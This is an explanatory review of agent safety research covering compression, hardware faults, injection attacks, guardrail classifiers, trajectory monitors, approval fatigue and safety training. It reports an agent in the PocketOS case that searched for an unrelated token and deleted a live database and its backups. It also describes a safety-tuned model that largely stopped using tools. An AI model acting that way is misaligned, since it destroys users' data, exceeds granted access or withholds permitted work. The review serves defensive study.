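The 8-bit models were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, even though 8-bit rounding is much finer. The extra training therefore probably caused most of the harm, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who downloads a compressed model should find out whether the compression involved training, and on what data.

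All three studies tested written answers rather than tool calls. Models often refuse less when they have tools, even before compression, so an operator can't assume that a compressed model that still refuses in chat will also refuse as an agent.

### Two flipped bits in one weight

A memory fault can change a number much more than rounding does. One common 16-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its order of magnitude and seven for its remaining digits. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the highest magnitude bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

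In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied what random faults do to agents, using 6,814 runs across 218 tasks. In more than 4,300 of these runs, they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, leaving it corrupted for the whole run. The tasks came from HomeBench (smart-home commands), AgentDojo (resistance to prompt injection) and the *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios.

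Two kinds of error stood out in AgentDojo, "token storms" and malformed tool calls. In a token storm, the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. This happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulted runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from it. After a malformed tool call, agents still completed the task 24.4% of the time with Qwen3.6 27B, 25.9% with Qwen3.8 27B and 3.3% with Granite 4.1 30B. They recovered by noticing that nothing had changed and trying again, or by comparing the call with the tool's description.

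The paper gives no rate of malformed calls for runs without faults, so it is unclear how many such calls the faults caused. Qwen3.8 had an error rate of 61.4% for malformed calls but completed more tasks with faults than without, so it may well make many of them even when its weights are intact.

Faults increased the average output of Qwen3.6 by 38.0% across the three benchmarks. On HomeBench, output rose by 51.3%, while accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. Token storms, a few long runs that failed, produced 96.0% of the extra output, and in AgentDojo those runs never recovered. Rubey and colleagues' own figures therefore cast doubt on their claim that the extra output came from recovery.

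Some faulted agents wrote fluently and made valid tool calls that were wrong, such as an unjustified change to a transaction. These cases are more worrying than a token storm, which an output limit would stop, but the paper gives only examples and doesn't report how often they occurred.

### Did faults make agents more harmful?

The table compares runs without and with a fault. The first two columns of results come from AgentDojo and the last from the *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios.

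| Model | Completed the user's task | Followed an injected instruction | Took a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 56.0% → 52.3% | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.0% → 57.0% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 32.0% → 28.4% | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

The rise in harmful actions for Qwen3.6 is the only large change for the worse, and it may be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error and calls for more rigorous statistics. The percentages would fit 6 harmful actions in 18 clean runs and 38 in 90 faulted ones. With so few runs, a nine-point gap would not be surprising by chance alone. The other two models acted harmfully slightly less often with faults, so there is no good evidence that random faults generally make agents more harmful.

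Individual faults can matter even when the average effect is near zero. Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had led Qwen3.6 to follow an injected instruction, then ran the same corrupted model on every AgentDojo task. The fault raised the injection success rate from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack. The model completed 58.0% of its users' tasks, compared with 56.0% before the fault, so an operator who watched only task performance would not have noticed the problem.

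This shows that such faults exist, but not that they are common, because the researchers chose this one after seeing it cause a failure. If one fault in 1,000 raised the success rate of injections by 12 percentage points and the rest did nothing, the average rise would be 0.012 points, but someone who searched thousands of faults for a bad one would still find it. The danger also depends on how long the fault lasts, since it affects every agent that uses the corrupted copy of the model until someone reloads the weights.

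### How often do memory faults happen?

Data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large models, usually have error-correcting memory. It stores extra bits so the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a stored word and detect two. This memory would therefore normally detect the kind of faults used in the agent experiments.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 such double-bit errors on 848 GPUs over 855 days, or about one per GPU every 62 years. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 GPUs would see four or five a day. The rate in normal service should be lower, because all 32 errors came from six GPUs and most occurred while the operators were still testing the system.

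When the hardware detects a double-bit error, it tries to replace the damaged row of memory with a spare. If that fails, it can shut down the programs that were using the bad address. These measures kept the GPU working after about 71% of the errors, and most of the remaining errors left it unusable until a reset. A double-bit error therefore usually interrupts the agent rather than letting it continue with a corrupted weight.

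These protections sometimes fail. Four of the GPUs had errors that the hardware could not contain, and one such error continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. Three or more flipped bits can also escape detection. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, which used neutron beams to cause errors, proposes codes that would cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude.

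Error-correcting memory also can't catch a chip that calculates incorrectly. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, that had silently corrupted data while training language models. The cause was faulty circuits rather than memory. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and about 40% appeared after roughly a year of use. The paper also cites figures from Meta, which had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption, or about one case every eight days.

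A faulty circuit may give wrong results only occasionally and only for certain inputs, whereas a corrupted weight stays wrong. None of these studies measured how often either kind of fault changes what a deployed agent does. Phones, laptops and robots often lack error-correcting memory, so the data-centre figures may be too optimistic for agents that run on these devices.

For an operator with protected hardware, compression is probably a more pressing concern than memory faults, because rounding affects every run of a quantized model. Attackers who can choose which bits to flip are a separate danger, since a few targeted flips can do far more damage than random ones.

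### Finding and repairing the damage

The simplest check for a memory fault is to calculate a checksum of the weights and compare it with a stored value. This detects changes to the weights but not faulty arithmetic. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the model on a fixed test input and compares the model's final internal output with a stored copy, and any difference indicates a fault.

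Researchers flipped single random bits 500,000 times in each of ten models. Running a 200-token test input detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and increased running time by 1.0% to 7.7%. The flips it missed were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on the models' predictions. The comparison has to be exact, so the test must run under the same conditions each time, or harmless rounding differences could look like faults.

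LM-Fix checks the model after it writes a response but before the user receives it. For an agent, the check would have to come before the program executes each tool call. Reloading the weights after a call would not undo a payment, and the faulty model's text would remain in the context.

After detecting a fault, LM-Fix can recalculate the damaged weights from a small amount of stored data, which is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) also covers the case where no clean copy of the model is available. It strengthens and weakens each block of the model in turn and looks for the one with an abnormal effect on the model's errors. In one test, a single chosen bit flip cut the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 61% to 3.2%. Switching off the corrupted block raised accuracy to 51%, and restoring the weights from a clean copy brought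 it back fully.

This method detects faults by the damage they do to general performance, so it might miss a fault like the one that made injections more successful but left task performance intact. A model with a block switched off also needs new safety tests, because Karamat and colleagues measured only its accuracy.

Faulty circuits are harder to find, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues instead repeat the exact computation that went wrong and compare the results bit by bit with those from healthy chips. This method has resolved 40 training incidents.

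Damage from quantization needs a different remedy because the operator installed the rounded weights intentionally. Jang and colleagues checked each tool call before it ran and asked the model to correct any invalid one, up to three times. For the 4-bit Gemma 4 31B agent, this cut calls to missing tools from 38.3% to 2.9% and raised the final score from 65.4% to 71.3%, above the 66.7% of the uncorrected 16-bit version. It did not significantly improve any other model. The software can also prevent calls to missing tools entirely by restricting the model to the names of available tools when it makes a call.

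Neither remedy helps when the tool exists and the call is valid but harmful. To restore lost refusals, Chen and colleagues retrain only the compressed model's safety-critical weights, using the original model's behaviour as a guide, and report that this returns its safety to about the original level. An operator can look for both problems by running the 16-bit and 4-bit versions on the same tasks and comparing failed calls and refusals as well as final scores.

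## Which safeguards reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

Repairing a model's damaged weights restores its original behaviour, but even an undamaged model can delete a live database while trying to fix a login error. Other safeguards limit what an agent can access, check its actions before they run, predict how a task will unfold, or train the model to act more carefully. Most of them cause false alarms or leave work unfinished.

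### Limits on what an agent can reach

The simplest limit is a credential that permits only what the task needs. If the agent on the office server had an account that could delete files only in the downloads folder, it could not delete exports_old, whatever the model output. Someone has to work out those needs in advance, and a wrong guess can block useful work. Credentials can also be short-lived. Abdelwahab describes a newer way to connect agents to Railway, in which the user signs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent may use. This leaves no long-lived token on the computer for an agent to find.

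A sandbox limits the whole program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code. The operating system lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. In the web version, the real passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox. The agent gets a restricted credential, and a separate program checks each request before attaching the real one.

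Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, so it can save time as well as add protection. But it needs maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that it can damage a project folder it is allowed to change. Sandboxing would therefore not have protected exports_old if the sandbox had let the agent change it.

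Delayed deletion and separate backups let someone reverse an agent's mistake but don't prevent it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the 48-hour delay on API deletions as protection against runaway scripts and overeager agents, and the company now delays the deletion of backups too. The drawbacks are small, since the data is stored for only two more days and only customers who want it gone immediately are affected by the wait. But neither measure can undo a leak or recover a payment.

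### Does a person's approval help?

When an agent must ask a person to approve every action, the person soon approves almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

A controlled study gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from repeated approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

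Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and people protecting their own work may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

People also turn off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

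Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans for quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read what they approve when decisions are infrequent and easy to understand. Requiring approval is therefore likely to work better for a few important actions than for every command.

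### Rules and guardrail models

In rule-based enforcement, a program checks each proposed action against fixed conditions. A rule for the office server might block any deletion outside the downloads folder until the owner agrees. These checks are fast and consistent, but people have to write the rules, which cover only the dangers they thought of.

A guardrail model can interpret situations that no rule describes. Anthropic's classifier is a language model that compares the agent's action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't influence the verdict by claiming without evidence that exports_old is an outdated copy.

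The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check for suspicious actions, then reasons about the ones it flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

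If one call in 1,000 were dangerous (an illustrative rate), the full classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous calls in 10,000 and raise 40 false alarms. The first stage alone would stop about nine but raise 850 false alarms. A false alarm usually delays the agent by one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts a person for input.

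Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the classifier had a miss rate of 81% in deliberately ambiguous situations, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on how clear the user's permission is.

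### Stop the agent or explain the problem?

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small guardrail model called TS-Guard. Before each tool call, it checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an injected instruction and whether the call is safe. It also writes a short explanation.

A warning can end the task, or the agent can receive the explanation and continue. The table shows results for two older models on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark.

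| Response to a warning | GPT-4o followed the injection | GPT-4o completed the user's task | Qwen2.5 14B followed the injection | Qwen2.5 14B completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Explaining the problem to the agent prevented almost as many attacks as ending the task, without the loss of useful work. GPT-4o completed more tasks than it did without a guardrail, presumably because an agent that drops the attacker's instruction can return to the user's. Ordinary work with no attack would not see that gain. The setup that ended tasks also included a separate input filter, which may account for part of the difference.

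TS-Guard's explanation helped reduce unsafe behaviour. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B followed 26.0% of injected instructions when it received only TS-Guard's safety rating and 7.0% when it received the full output.

TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls in a set of AgentDojo records. The reported figures imply that it also flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, used as a guardrail on the same records, caught every unsafe call but flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

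### Predicting danger from the trajectory

Checking each action separately can miss danger that builds up over several individually harmless steps, such as when a household robot lights a stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. *ProbGuard* instead estimates the probability that the rest of a run will stay safe.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The program then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another, and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

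(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of observed moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding one to each count keeps the program from treating a possible move as impossible just because it doesn't appear in the recorded runs.

From these probabilities, the program calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. It intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it more cautious. In the paper's stove example, the chance of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the program warns the agent, which can then turn off the stove before leaving.

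The table shows results for a GPT-4o-mini agent in a simulated home.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all the harm, but about 87% of its runs ended safely without completing the task. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at a θ of 0.5. As with TS-Guard, an agent that learns about a problem can often work around it safely.

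The researchers measured false alarms only in a driving simulator, whose software is not a language model. At a θ of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, and 0.01 seconds is too short to do anything. At 0.7, many warnings came much earlier, but the false-alarm rate was 100%.

The method assumes that the current state fully summarises the past, but this assumption failed when Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on their own chain of risk levels. The method also learned from only 30 recorded runs per task. By the paper's analysis, a formal guarantee for the household agent would require at least 530 runs.

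*ProbGuard* also compares its prediction method with AgentSpec, a rule-based system, but reports only that prediction used 12% fewer tokens. It gives no figures on which prevents more harm.

### What safety training costs

Safety training for agents changes what the model tends to do, while the other safeguards leave the model as it is. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples of refused harmful requests and ordinary tool use. The share of harmful requests it handled safely at the start of a session rose from 44.1% to 91.4%. But its score fell from 64% to 17% on multi-turn tool-calling tasks, and from 85.6% to 64.8% on a simpler test.

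The fine-tuned model was safer partly because it had mostly stopped calling tools. The original evaluation of the training data showed little loss of usefulness, but it used easier tasks. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, so it shows how much usefulness fine-tuning can remove but not the typical loss.

Measures that don't require fine-tuning came close to the same level of safety. Sun and colleagues had the model complete 20 ordinary tasks before the harmful request and added a safety instruction to its system prompt. The original model then acted safely 86.9% of the time, about the same as the fine-tuned model after 20 tasks (86.2%). The researchers did not measure how the safety instruction affected the tool-calling scores. Adding examples of refusals to the context was less dependable. On a second benchmark, it reduced one larger Qwen model's rate of safe behaviour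 from 63% to 22%.

### Rewarding careful tool use

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained agents with reinforcement learning based on rubrics, which are checklists written for each task. A rubric covers the choice of tools, the arguments, the final response and helpfulness. If an attempt meets a weighted share p of the criteria in one of these areas, its score there is

2p − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the reward is a weighted average across the four areas. Training compares the rewards of eight attempts at each task.

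The researchers compared this method with four others on Qwen3-8B. The risk score averages the results of four safety benchmarks.

| Training | Average risk score | Followed indirect prompt injections | Tool-calling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 5.5% | 83.7% |
| Imitating safe trajectories | 39.1% | 21.9% | 57.6% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of better and worse attempts | 37.6% | 4.0% | 60.7% |
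| Reinforcement learning with a guardrail model's verdict | 26.0% | 2.8% | 79.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with simple rules | 24.2% | 2.3% | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with rubrics | 15.9% | 0.1% | 79.5% |

Rubric training lowered tool-calling scores by 4.2 points, compared with 47 points in the Qwen3-4B experiment. That comparison favours the rubrics, because the *RUBAS* test left out the multi-turn tasks on which Qwen3-4B did badly. The imitation method in the table is a fairer comparison. It lowered scores by 26 points and reduced risk much less than rubric training did.

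Reinforcement learning seems to account for most of the reduction in risk, but rubrics reduced it further. On Qwen3-8B, simple rules lowered the risk score by 28.5 points and rubrics lowered it by 36.8. On Qwen3-14B, the risk scores were much closer (26.4% with rules and 24.8% with rubrics). But the simple rules reduced a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to a tool-calling score of zero. With rubrics, its risk score fell from 37.1% to 28.2% and its tool-calling score rose slightly.

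For harmless requests, the simple rules reward any completed attempt that calls a tool, so deleting exports_old would earn the full reward. A rubric can require the agent to check first. In one of the paper's examples, when a user asked to "clear unnecessary files", most of the other versions deleted files, while the rubric-trained model asked for confirmation. The researchers picked this example, so it shows what the training aims for but is weaker evidence of how reliably it works. Training conversations had at most four turns, far fewer than many real tasks take.

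### Would any of this have saved the PocketOS database?

The PocketOS agent ran into a login problem and decided to delete a volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent one request that deleted both the volume and the backups. The table shows how each safeguard applies to that sequence.

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| A token limited to the test environment | Yes, because Railway's system would have rejected the request |
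| Keeping the token outside the agent's sandbox | Yes, because the agent could not have found it |
| A 48-hour delay for volumes and backups | It would not have stopped the request, but PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
| A separate backup with a tested restore procedure | It would not have stopped the deletion, but the outage would have been shorter |
| A person's approval | Doubtful |
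| A rule against deleting volumes | Yes, if someone had written it |
| A guardrail model | Probably |
| Prediction from the trajectory | Unlikely |
| Safety training | Possibly, if the training rewarded checking before deletion |

Requiring approval probably would not have prevented the harm, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A tired reviewer would have had to notice that the volume belonged to the live system.

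A guardrail model would have had two chances to stop the agent, first when it searched for other tokens after a login error, which Anthropic lists among the things its classifier should block, and again at the deletion. If each check independently had a 17% chance of missing the danger, both would miss it about 3% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a classifier that misreads the user's permission once may do so again.

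*ProbGuard* would have needed recorded runs to learn from and an expert to define this danger in advance. A single request caused all the damage, which also left little time to intervene.

### Should developers rely on limits or on the model?

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that prompt injection, tool misuse and corrupted memory often share a cause: the system fails to separate untrusted text from control over its tools. They conclude that developers should enforce this separation in software, not through instructions in a prompt. Engineers can also test a software limit directly, whereas training gives no comparable assurance. In one benchmark, direct prompt injections still succeeded against Qwen3-14B 78% of the time after rubric training.

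The opposing view is that the model itself must behave well, because limits can't take away an ability the task requires. An agent that cleans up a disk must be able to delete files, and a permission system can't tell whether a folder called exports_old is still needed. Limits can also fail, as they did when a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's hacking tests to the internet. The models' own restraint was then the only protection left for outside organisations, and it often failed.

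In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with permission checks off, prompt injections succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against recent Claude models and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic review lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.83%, still far above the rate for the Claude models without checks. This is good evidence that a model's own behaviour can prevent most attacks of a given kind, but weak evidence about mistakes made without an attacker.

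Few people hold either view without qualification. Loye and colleagues, who developed a training method, recommend combining it with monitoring and human confirmation for high-impact actions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much two imperfect safeguards reduce harm when combined. If a limit has a gap in 1% of deployments and the model would misuse a gap 1% of the time, harm occurs in one deployment in 10,000, provided the two failures are independent.

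The limits placed on agents often have gaps. An agent that keeps trying after it gets stuck is more likely to find one, as the PocketOS agent did when it looked for another token. The same limit therefore protects less well against a persistent agent than against one that stops and asks.
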